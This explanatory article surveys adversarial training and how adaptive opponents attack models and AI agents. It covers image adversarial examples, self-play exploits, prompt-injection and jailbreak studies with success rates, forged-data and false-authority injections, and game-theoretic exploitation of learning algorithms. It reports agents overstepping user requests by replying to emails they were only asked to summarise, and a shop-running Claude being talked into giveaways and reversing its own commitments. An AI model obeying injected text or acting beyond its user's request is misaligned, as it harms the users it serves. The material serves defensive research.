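# How adaptive opponents manipulate AI models, and how far adversarial training protects against them

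## Background: training for the average case and training for an opponent

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making machine-learning models harder to manipulate. Engineers attack a model during training and train it on the attacks. The methods grew out of work on spam filters and image classifiers. AI companies now also apply them to language models and to agents, which are language models that can use tools to read a mailbox, edit code or operate a website. These methods are needed because ordinary training minimises a model's average error, not its error on inputs chosen by an opponent.

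### Two objectives

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a photograph with the word "panda" or an email with the label "spam". A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is, with zero for a perfect answer. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over the examples. Engineers ultimately want a low average loss on the inputs the model will receive later, and they estimate this average on a test set, a batch of examples kept out of training.

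This is naive training. It treats inputs as draws from a fixed source, rather like the weather, and takes no account of anybody who picks them after studying the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the ordinary aim and its adversarial counterpart in one notation:

$$\text{average case:}\qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

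$$\text{with an opponent:}\qquad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for an input, y for its correct answer, L for the loss and 𝔼 for the average over inputs. The new symbols are δ, a change the opponent makes to the input, and S, the set of changes the opponent may choose from. For images, S might contain every change that alters each pixel by at most some small amount. In a board game such as Go, the opponent's moves correspond to δ.

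The second line is easiest to read from the inside out. In the inner problem, the opponent looks for the allowed change to each input that raises the loss the most. In the outer problem, the engineer looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied how to minimise the maximum risk. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, describe the same problem as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses.

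The second objective still averages over inputs, so a model can score well on it and fail badly on a handful of them. It also covers only the changes in S. If the worst-case loss is tiny for an image, no change in S will fool the model on that image, but a change outside S still might.

A model can do almost perfectly on the average-case objective and as badly as possible against an opponent. Suppose that it fails on one input in a million, with a loss of 1, and answers everything else perfectly. Its average loss is 0.000001. A test set of 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of containing even one of the bad inputs, so the engineers will probably never come across one, and fixing the fault would barely reduce the average loss if they did. An opponent who can find a bad input and send it to the model causes a loss of 1 every time. If the opponent can't do both, the failure still happens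 only by chance, on about one input in a million.

Failures in image classifiers turned out to be easy to find. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared chosen changes with random ones on pictures of handwritten digits. When they chose changes to raise the model's error, with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the model classified none of the digits correctly. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to people, but the model still classified 51% of them correctly. They suggested, as a possible explanation, that the bad inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so dense that one lies close to nearly every ordinary image. They added that they did not deeply understand how often such inputs occur. If the suggestion is right, a single model can come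 close to the best possible value on the first objective while coming close to the worst on the second.

### Describing an attack

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the opponent wants, what it knows, what it may change and what resources it has. For an image classifier, this could be as short as "knows every parameter, wants any wrong label, may shift each pixel by up to 0.3, may compute for a day". Agents need a longer one. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public contest in which each attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. The attackers knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. They could read the conversation up to that point and see which tools the agent had used, but not the tools' full definitions.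 The agent then had a single turn to respond, and in most scenarios the attack also had to leave no trace in its final reply. Real attackers usually know less about a stranger's conversation, but they can sometimes follow up over several turns, which the contest did not allow.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers by how much of the model they can see. Some can inspect its parameters and internal states, some see only its output scores, and some see only the finished answer. They assume a large computing budget in every case, since a defence that can be broken in a day on rented processors offers little security.

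A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the model, as when a tester runs an old list of tricks on a new system. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, refines the attack by trying it on the model, or does both. For example, an adaptive tester might read each refusal and rewrite the request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. Static attempts to disguise the request almost always failed, and most of the successful attacks were iterative ones that adapted to the model.

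Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as research for a novel. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text or images in material the model will read, so that the model serves the attacker instead of the user. In one of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. Hidden instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the mixing of untrusted input with a trusted party's instructions, and calls attacks through outside material "indirect".

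The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which it achieves its goal. What counts as a case can vary between papers. Dziemian and colleagues treat each attempt as a case, so clumsy attempts count as much as skilled ones. Their 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% overall. Rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

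ASR@k allows k attempts at each case and counts the attack as successful if any attempt works. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from the security firm Gray Swan: with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and in 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. The result depends heavily on k. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed about 7% of the time and 100 attempts about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and some cases may withstand every attempt, so a single-attempt rate cannot be safely converted into an ASR@k.

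### From spam filters to agents

Spam made this a practical problem early on. A common type of filter, naive Bayes, adds up the evidence from each word that an email is spam. Spammers learned to pad their messages with innocent words until the filter let them through. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between a filter and a spammer, in which every change to a message counts against the spammer and every message that gets through counts in the spammer's favour. In one experiment, the spammer could add up to 20 words to an email. The plain filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails before the padding and all 481 after it. A second filter, which checked whether each message could be padded spam, missed 93.

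That recovery depended on the generous assumptions that the second filter was designed with full knowledge of the spammer's costs and method, and that the spammer still believed the plain filter was in place. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, the adversary-aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but the two sides never reached a stable outcome. Words useful for padding became signs of spam, spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that no real attacker has perfect knowledge of a filter, and studied an attacker who must first learn how the filter works.

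The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' work wants to sell something, and will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it stops selling. The opponent in the second objective above, by contrast, is satisfied with any error. Ehrenberg and colleagues argue that training against such an opponent is needlessly conservative, since someone who tampers with road signs gains more from some confusions than from others. Their alternative requires the engineer to know or guess something about the attacker's motives, and it protects less well if the guess is wrong.

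Szegedy and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. For every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that people could hardly see. They made one well-known network label a whole series of photographs "ostrich". The attacks also worked across models to some extent. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, built attacks on one, and enlarged them somewhat. The other network then got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with under 3% for random noise of the same size, so an attacker might not need access to the target. Adding such examples to the training data somewhat improved accuracy on unaltered images, but each example took a slow search to produce.

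*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced an attack that needs only one calculation per image, which made it practical to remake the attacks continually against the current version of the model during training. Training this way reduced error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same magnitude left the error between 86% and 90%, so the improvement came from training against an opponent. However, the 17.9% was measured using the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Mądry and colleagues later found that, when the allowed changes were large, networks trained this way had no resistance to an attack that takes several steps.

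Mądry and colleagues therefore trained against the multi-step attack. Their ordinary digit classifier classified 99.2% of clean images correctly but only 6.4% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, the same kind of network classified 89.3% correctly under the strongest attack they tested. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the trained network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones, which they called "still far from satisfactory". Theorists are still studying the subject, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates.

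Much of this method is hard to apply to language models. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, and swapping one word can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably. There is also no obvious small S, because whoever writes an email can fill it with any text. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers first adapted the image methods and got slow, unreliable attacks. One well-known example uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to tune a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better. Without strong automatic attacks, many developers went back to testing their defences on fixed lists of old attack texts. Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing is in a worse state for language models than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

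The large AI companies have begun to train their strongest models against injected instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) thinks this makes attacks much harder to pull off. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, and says that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. If those attempts were independent draws from one pool of attackers, they would put that pool's success rate below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but this limit would not apply to a better attacker from outside the pool.

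## Why a model trained without an opponent can be steered

Engineers usually freeze a model's parameters before release so that people use the same model that was tested. Freezing also helps attackers, who can take their time finding a trick and then reuse it. Both the tricks and the evidence about why they work vary with the kind of model. Models that keep learning after release have additional weaknesses, which the next section covers.

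### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means "panda". For one photograph of a panda, the total is 5, so the classifier labels it correctly with a margin of 5.

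If every pixel changes by 0.1, up or down at random, each change moves the total by 0.001, but about half push it up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so the total stays close to 5.

An attacker who knows the weights can do much better by lowering every pixel with a positive weight and raising every pixel with a negative one. Each of the 10,000 changes then lowers the total by 0.001, so it falls by 10, from 5 to −5, and the answer flips. Any change over 0.05 per pixel would have been enough. Random changes would have to be about a hundred times that size for their typical effect to match the margin.

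With ε for the size of each change, m for the average size of a weight and n for the number of inputs, the two effects are:

$$\text{chosen changes: } \varepsilon m n \qquad\qquad \text{random changes: } \varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$$

The attacker's advantage over chance is therefore √n. It is 10 for 100 inputs, 100 for 10,000, and nearly 390 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, which has three numbers per pixel.

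The argument comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who also tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of the clean digits wrong, and 99% wrong after each pixel was shifted by 0.25 in a direction chosen to cause errors. Training without an opponent favors small weights on pixels that carry a little evidence, because these weights slightly lower the average loss.

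Deep networks aren't linear, but the same attack works on them. The attacker calculates how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the loss, then moves every pixel one step in the direction that increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of this one-step attack as evidence that networks behave almost linearly around ordinary images, but later measurements contradict this. Many networks are made up of linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lay on different pieces, and that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The adding-up argument is therefore exact for linear classifiers and a useful approximation for building attacks on deep networks, but it can't fully explain why deep networks fail.

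### Predictive but fragile features

Another explanation starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary pictures contain patterns which really do predict the label but which a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the opponent has picked the worst change δ from the allowed set S:

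$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A fragile feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs but not on inputs that an opponent has slightly altered. Naive training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that people can't see.

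Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They picked a new class for each training picture, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with the new class. To a person, the resulting training set consists of barely altered pictures with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on this set and tested the network on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

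The fresh network scored 63.3% when the new classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. A little of the visible content of the new class can leak into the altered pictures in this version and account for a small part of the score. In a harsher version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the visible content would learn to be wrong. The fresh network still scored 43.7%. It can only have learned this from the small alterations, and since what it learned carried over to untouched pictures, the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in those pictures.

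Szegedy and colleagues had found that an attack built on one network often works on another. The theory also suggests why this happens, which is that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and attacks built on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

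Attacks may not all work this way, as Ilyas and colleagues concede. Preetum Nakkiran had already built attacks that fooled one network without affecting others trained the same way. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both the original experiment and Nakkiran's variation on it.

| Attacks used to alter the training pictures | Score, random new labels | Score, fixed new labels |
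|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks, Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Ordinary attacks, Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Attacks built not to affect other networks, Crawford and colleagues | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The result in the last row is about what guessing would give, so the fresh network learned nothing about real pictures from those attacks. They seem to exploit weaknesses specific to one set of parameters. They are also easily undone. After small random crops, rotations and colour shifts, about 86% of the pictures went back to their correct label, while about 95% of ordinary attacks still worked.

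Crawford and colleagues measured how common such blind spots are by comparing the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. When the attacker could shift each pixel by at most 3 steps on a scale of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks barely changed the outputs of the other four. At 8 steps, the share was 0.2%. Attackers therefore rely heavily on quirks of the individual network when they can make only very small changes, but mostly on fragile features when they can make larger ones.

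Researchers also disagree about whether removing fragile features is enough. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and found that naive training on them gave some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way classified 42.2% of pictures correctly under the 3-step attack, against 3.7% for an ordinary one. Under the 8-step attack it classified only 2.0% correctly, while the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which questions whether fragile features are useful in any general sense, treats this gap as a sign that robust features are not enough. Crawford and colleagues disagree, because most of the successful 8-step attacks again worked through fragile features, which the network had learned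 even from the filtered pictures.

### What self-play leaves out

A program that learns a game by self-play can still be vulnerable to an outside opponent, even though it faces opponents during training. It plays copies of itself, usually recent or older versions, and adjusts its parameters towards whatever wins. It becomes good in the situations these copies create, but an outsider who plays quite differently can create different ones.

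Self-play also relies on the game being transitive, meaning roughly that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if each player v has a single rating f(v) and the result of a match depends only on the difference:

$$\text{result}(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In games where a version that beats its predecessor also beats everyone the predecessor could beat, self-play steadily produces stronger versions. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game where this fails. A program that always plays rock will learn paper from playing its copy, then scissors, then rock again. Every version beats the one before it, but none is better overall than the first. An opponent who knows which version is in use can win every time, so each version has the highest possible exploitability,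 which is the amount that an opponent trained specifically against a fixed model can gain. Choosing among the three moves at random with equal probability would reduce exploitability to zero.

Balduzzi and colleagues study zero-sum games in which both players have the same options, and prove that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. They also point out that watching a limited group of players isn't enough to measure the cyclic part, because a player who looks clearly inferior may beat someone outside the group.

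Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, found such players in games where skill seems to matter most. They used simulated human-shaped robots that another team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it by trial and error, with a reward only for winning. The new blocker could only move its own body, and couldn't inspect the runner's parameters or directly alter its inputs. Its training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's total, and ran for about eight hours on four processor cores.

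The blocker from the original self-play won 47% of games against this runner. The new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers blindfolded the runner by fixing its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blindfolded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, but its losses against the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%. This shows that the adversarial blocker had won through what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. The four results form a cycle: the ordinary blocker beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the adversarial blocker, which beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the ordinary blocker.

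Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the result. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won under 1% of games against the same runner, although they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. The attack was less reliable in other settings. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45%, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack also did poorly when four-legged robots replaced the human-shaped ones. Gleave and colleagues connect this with the attacker controlling fewer values, 15 joint readings instead of 24, which would fit the adding-up argument. But four-legged robots may simply be harder to topple, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

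They then trained the runner further against the adversarial blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversarial blocker forgot how to play against the ordinary one. Training against both preserved most of the runner's skill, though the ordinary blocker now won 57% of games. When the researchers repeated the attack on these retrained runners, new adversarial blockers won at least as often as the first had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner. Tripping is harder to defend against, so the extra training may have made the runner less easily confused, but it was still easy to beat. KataGo, which is far better at Go than the simulated wrestlers are at wrestling, had comparable weaknesses.

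### Instructions and data in one stream

A language-model agent receives everything as one long text: its developer's rules, the user's request, and whatever its tools bring back, such as emails and web pages. Markers show where each part begins, but the markers are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat one part as instructions and another as information. Conventional software can enforce this division. For example, a well-built database stores whatever a customer types as their name without running it as a command, even if it contains one. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, regard the lack of this division in agents as the root cause of prompt injection.

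Their experiments concern a less obvious confusion, between trustworthy and untrustworthy data. The mail service fills in an email's sender field, but the body can contain anything. If text in the body imitates the layout of a second email, the model may read it as a real message from a colleague. The agent then continues the user's task using forged facts, though the attacker has given it no orders. The imitation needn't be exact, because a model infers what the layout probably means, whereas a conventional program would reject the error. Across six models, these forgeries succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with a common data format and in 33.3% to 100% with the structure of web pages. Against the best-defended agents, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, and forged data up to 50%. The defences had evidently taught agents to ignore orders in the wrong place, but not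 to tell reliably where a piece of text came from.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think that "instructions hidden in data" is too narrow a description of prompt injection. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent that handles refunds has to consider approvals, but this one may be false. They wrote 4,200 pairs of businesslike emails that differed in a single clause. One version claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other merely said that a reply would be acceptable or made an ordinary request. Two widely used injection detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

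The researchers also gave the emails to an agent whose user had asked only for a summary, so it should not have sent anything. Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. A version with extra training against injections replied more often, to 88.2% and 85.1%. Yet neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 cruder injections that people had written for a public contest. These results suggest that agents overstep what the user asked for when a polite email gives them the opportunity. They are weaker evidence that agents believe claims of authority, because the false claim added only three or four percentage points.

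### Agents that buy and sell

Developers also train language models to be helpful, typically by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Helpfulness works well with an honest user but may be a disadvantage when the model deals with a salesman. Several experiments have put agents into trades where the other side has its own interests.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented businesses. The customers wanted a Mexican meal or a building contractor, and each shopping agent had to find the business that met all of its customer's requirements at the lowest price. In the manipulation tests, a business's description could include false credentials, false claims of popularity, scare stories about competitors, or a mild or strong prompt injection.

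Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the dishonest business usually averaged fewer than 1 of 3 possible payments, though the strong injection raised this to 1.6 for Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment, and false credentials and invented popularity also worked on the small models. The researchers wrote all these texts in advance, so even the best results apply only to static attacks.

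A seller could also win without lying, by making the first offer. When several businesses made offers, the agents took the first one in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely took the third. GPT-4.1 showed the least bias, in the contractor market, where it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted false descriptions, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Nobody was attacking the agents in this test, but a business that learned of the habit could profit by answering faster than its competitors. Bansal and colleagues measured the bias well but did not test its cause, which they suggest is a limitation in how language models handle decisions that unfold over time.

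A longer conversation gives an opponent more opportunities to manipulate a model. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tests an assistant that has access to its user's emails, calendar and bank records and must plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance. The assistant deals with a malicious agent, which ties its demands to the task. The agent might ask for a family's medical plans to "find a suitable house", or suggest cancelling appointments to make time for viewings. The benchmark has 12 fictional users and 864 attacks, of which 611 seek private information and 253 try to cause a harmful action or an unsuitable purchase. Upselling makes up about 61% of that second group.

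Across seven models, the privacy attacks succeeded in 37% to 88% of cases and the other attacks in 2% to 60%. The more capable models planned better and leaked more. Gomaa and colleagues attribute the failures to an inability to tell legitimate cooperation from pressure. But the task requires sharing some information. An insurer, for example, needs to know roughly what a house contains, but doesn't need an itemised list. An assistant that shares more will tend both to plan better and to leak more, so the same pattern could appear even if the models were equally gullible.

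Anthropic's *Project Vend* was the least controlled and most lifelike of these experiments. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to make it misbehave. It refused requests for harmful material, but customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claude agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

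Manipulation was only one reason the shop lost money. The model running the shop also passed up $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15, and it priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't looked up what they cost.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent as the first one's manager. The shop agent also had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop then had few loss-making weeks. After the manager was added, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Customers could still fool the shop agent. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the manager, and the agent eventually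 announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive.

Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice. This idea is plausible and would also fit the unrequested replies in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test, but it remains a conjecture. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and customers were growing tired of haggling, so the fall in discounts can't be attributed to any one cause. A proper test would run the same shop with two versions of one model that differ only in how strongly training rewarded helpfulness.

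## How an opponent exploits a model that keeps learning

An attacker can only exploit the weaknesses a frozen model already has, but can create new ones in a model that keeps learning after release, because the attacker's behaviour becomes part of the model's training data. This matters in commerce, where sellers on marketplaces such as Airbnb, eBay and Amazon already use algorithms for repeated decisions (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*).

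Learning programs often treat an opponent as a fixed part of the environment, like a slot machine with unknown odds. They identify the action that has worked best so far and choose it more often. An opponent who anticipates this can accept a loss now to steer the program towards actions that are more profitable for the opponent later.

### Baiting a learner

Suppose an opponent and a learner play the following game many times. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's.

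| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Opponent plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The opponent scores one point more with Up than with Down, whatever the learner does. If the opponent always plays Up, the learner does best with Left, and each scores 1 point. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

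Suppose the opponent picks Up at random in 49% of rounds and Down in 51%. The learner averages 0.49 per round from Left and 0.51 from Right, so it settles on Right. The opponent earns 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 per round, and the learner earns 0.51. The opponent earns one point less each time it plays Down instead of Up, but two points more in every round because the learner plays Right instead of Left.

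By its own standard, the learner made no mistake, because sticking with Left against the same moves would have earned it only 0.49. But if the opponent saw that the learner would never leave Left, the opponent's best move would be to return to Up, and the learner would then get 1. The learner's error is to treat the opponent's moves as fixed, when they depend on how the learner responds.

The most that the opponent can earn this way is its Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. This is what a player earns by committing to a strategy first and letting the other player choose the best reply. If α is the opponent's mix of moves, b is the learner's reply, and u_O and u_L are their payoffs, then:

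$$V = \max_{\alpha,\, b}\; u_O(\alpha, b) \quad \text{where } b \text{ maximises } u_L(\alpha, b)$$

Here V is 2.5, and the opponent's payoff approaches it as the share of Up rises towards one half. Against a learner, the opponent only has to keep playing the same mix until the learner has adapted, without announcing anything.

### What "no regret" guarantees

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee called no regret. Regret compares what the learner earned over T rounds with what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent moves, with a_t for the opponent's move in round t and b_t for the learner's:

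$$\text{Regret} = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b_t)$$

A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an opponent can still secure almost V per round against any such learner, under a mild condition on the game. The no-regret guarantee therefore doesn't stop the learner in the example from falling from 1 to about 0.5.

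They also ask when the opponent can get more than V. It can't if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, or if the learner has only two actions, so 2.5 is the ceiling in the example. With three actions, the opponent can sometimes exceed V against a mean-based learner, which almost always picks the action with the best total so far. Several of the standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. Deng and colleagues prove the point with a game like this one:

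| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its gains when the learner plays Right don't outweigh its losses.

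The opponent can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, instead of committing to one mix. After the first half, the learner's running totals are 5 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle. Left then loses a point per round, so the learner switches to Right after about five rounds. Middle is now the best action in each round, but its total is so far behind that it catches up only at the end. The opponent collects 2 points in each of about 495 rounds, or nearly 1 per round over the whole game. The learner finishes with roughly 0 points and has no regret, because no single action would have done better.

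Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action the learner used, it compares the learner's score in those rounds with what the best other action would have scored in the same rounds. Replacing Right with Middle would have earned the learner about 495 points, so its swap regret is large. A learner built to keep swap regret low starts collecting fresh evidence when it switches to Right, as Hartline explains, and soon moves on to Middle.

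Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average more than V against a learner with no swap regret. Across the rounds in which such a learner takes a given action, that action is close to the best reply to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent therefore earns about what it would have earned by committing to that average behaviour, and V is the most it can earn by committing. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows conversely that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent earns well above V.

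Low swap regret limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. In the two-action game, a learner with no swap regret still ends up with about 0.5.

### Selling to a learner

The idea of overcharging a learner came from research on auctions. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at a random amount each time. In their example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer half the time, 0.50 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Over 1,200 rounds, the best fixed price brings in about 300.

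The seller can do better by giving the item away for 600 rounds and charging 1 for the next 600. The buyer learns separately for each value. When the item is worth 1, buying never loses money. When it is worth 0.50, the buyer gains 0.50 per free round and loses 0.50 per paid round, so buying looks worthwhile until the end. When it is worth 0.25, losses in the paid rounds cancel the gains from the free rounds by round 800, and the buyer stops. The seller earns 200 up to round 800 and another 200 after it, for a total of 400.

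With a more complex menu of offers, the seller can take almost the full value of the goods, about 600 here, from any mean-based buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several such buyers.

Braverman and colleagues explain that the buyer keeps paying 1 for something worth 0.50 because it can't tell whether the high prices are a new norm or a passing anomaly. They offer two remedies. If the buyer never bids above the item's value, the seller can earn only about 350 in the example. If the buyer also checks whether it would have done better by acting as though the item were worth less to it, the seller can earn only roughly what the best fixed price would bring in. With a value of 0.50, such a buyer would notice that it would have stopped buying at round 800 if it had followed its policy for a value of 0.25.

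The opponent may itself rely on a learning program. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who hand their decisions to no-regret agents and can misstate their goals to them. In one example, two firms with production costs of 0.50 per unit use agents to decide how much to produce. If both report their costs truthfully, each earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that its cost is 0.375, the agent produces more and the rival's agent learns to cut back. The first firm's profit rises to 1/32, and the rival's falls to 1/64. When both firms misreport as well as they can, each earns 1/50, less than if both had told the truth.

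### Attacks on Q-learners

These theorems describe what happens in the long run. Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024), in *Strategizing against Q-learners*, computed how much an opponent gains against one widely used algorithm, Q-learning. Their Q-learner estimates each action's payoff and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each round, it moves the chosen action's estimate 5% of the way towards the payoff it received.

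The opponent knows the algorithm and the payoffs and sees every move, so it can calculate the learner's estimates exactly. It treats these estimates as the state in a planning problem and chooses moves that push them where it wants. The researchers divided the range of each estimate into 100 steps so that a computer could solve this problem, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

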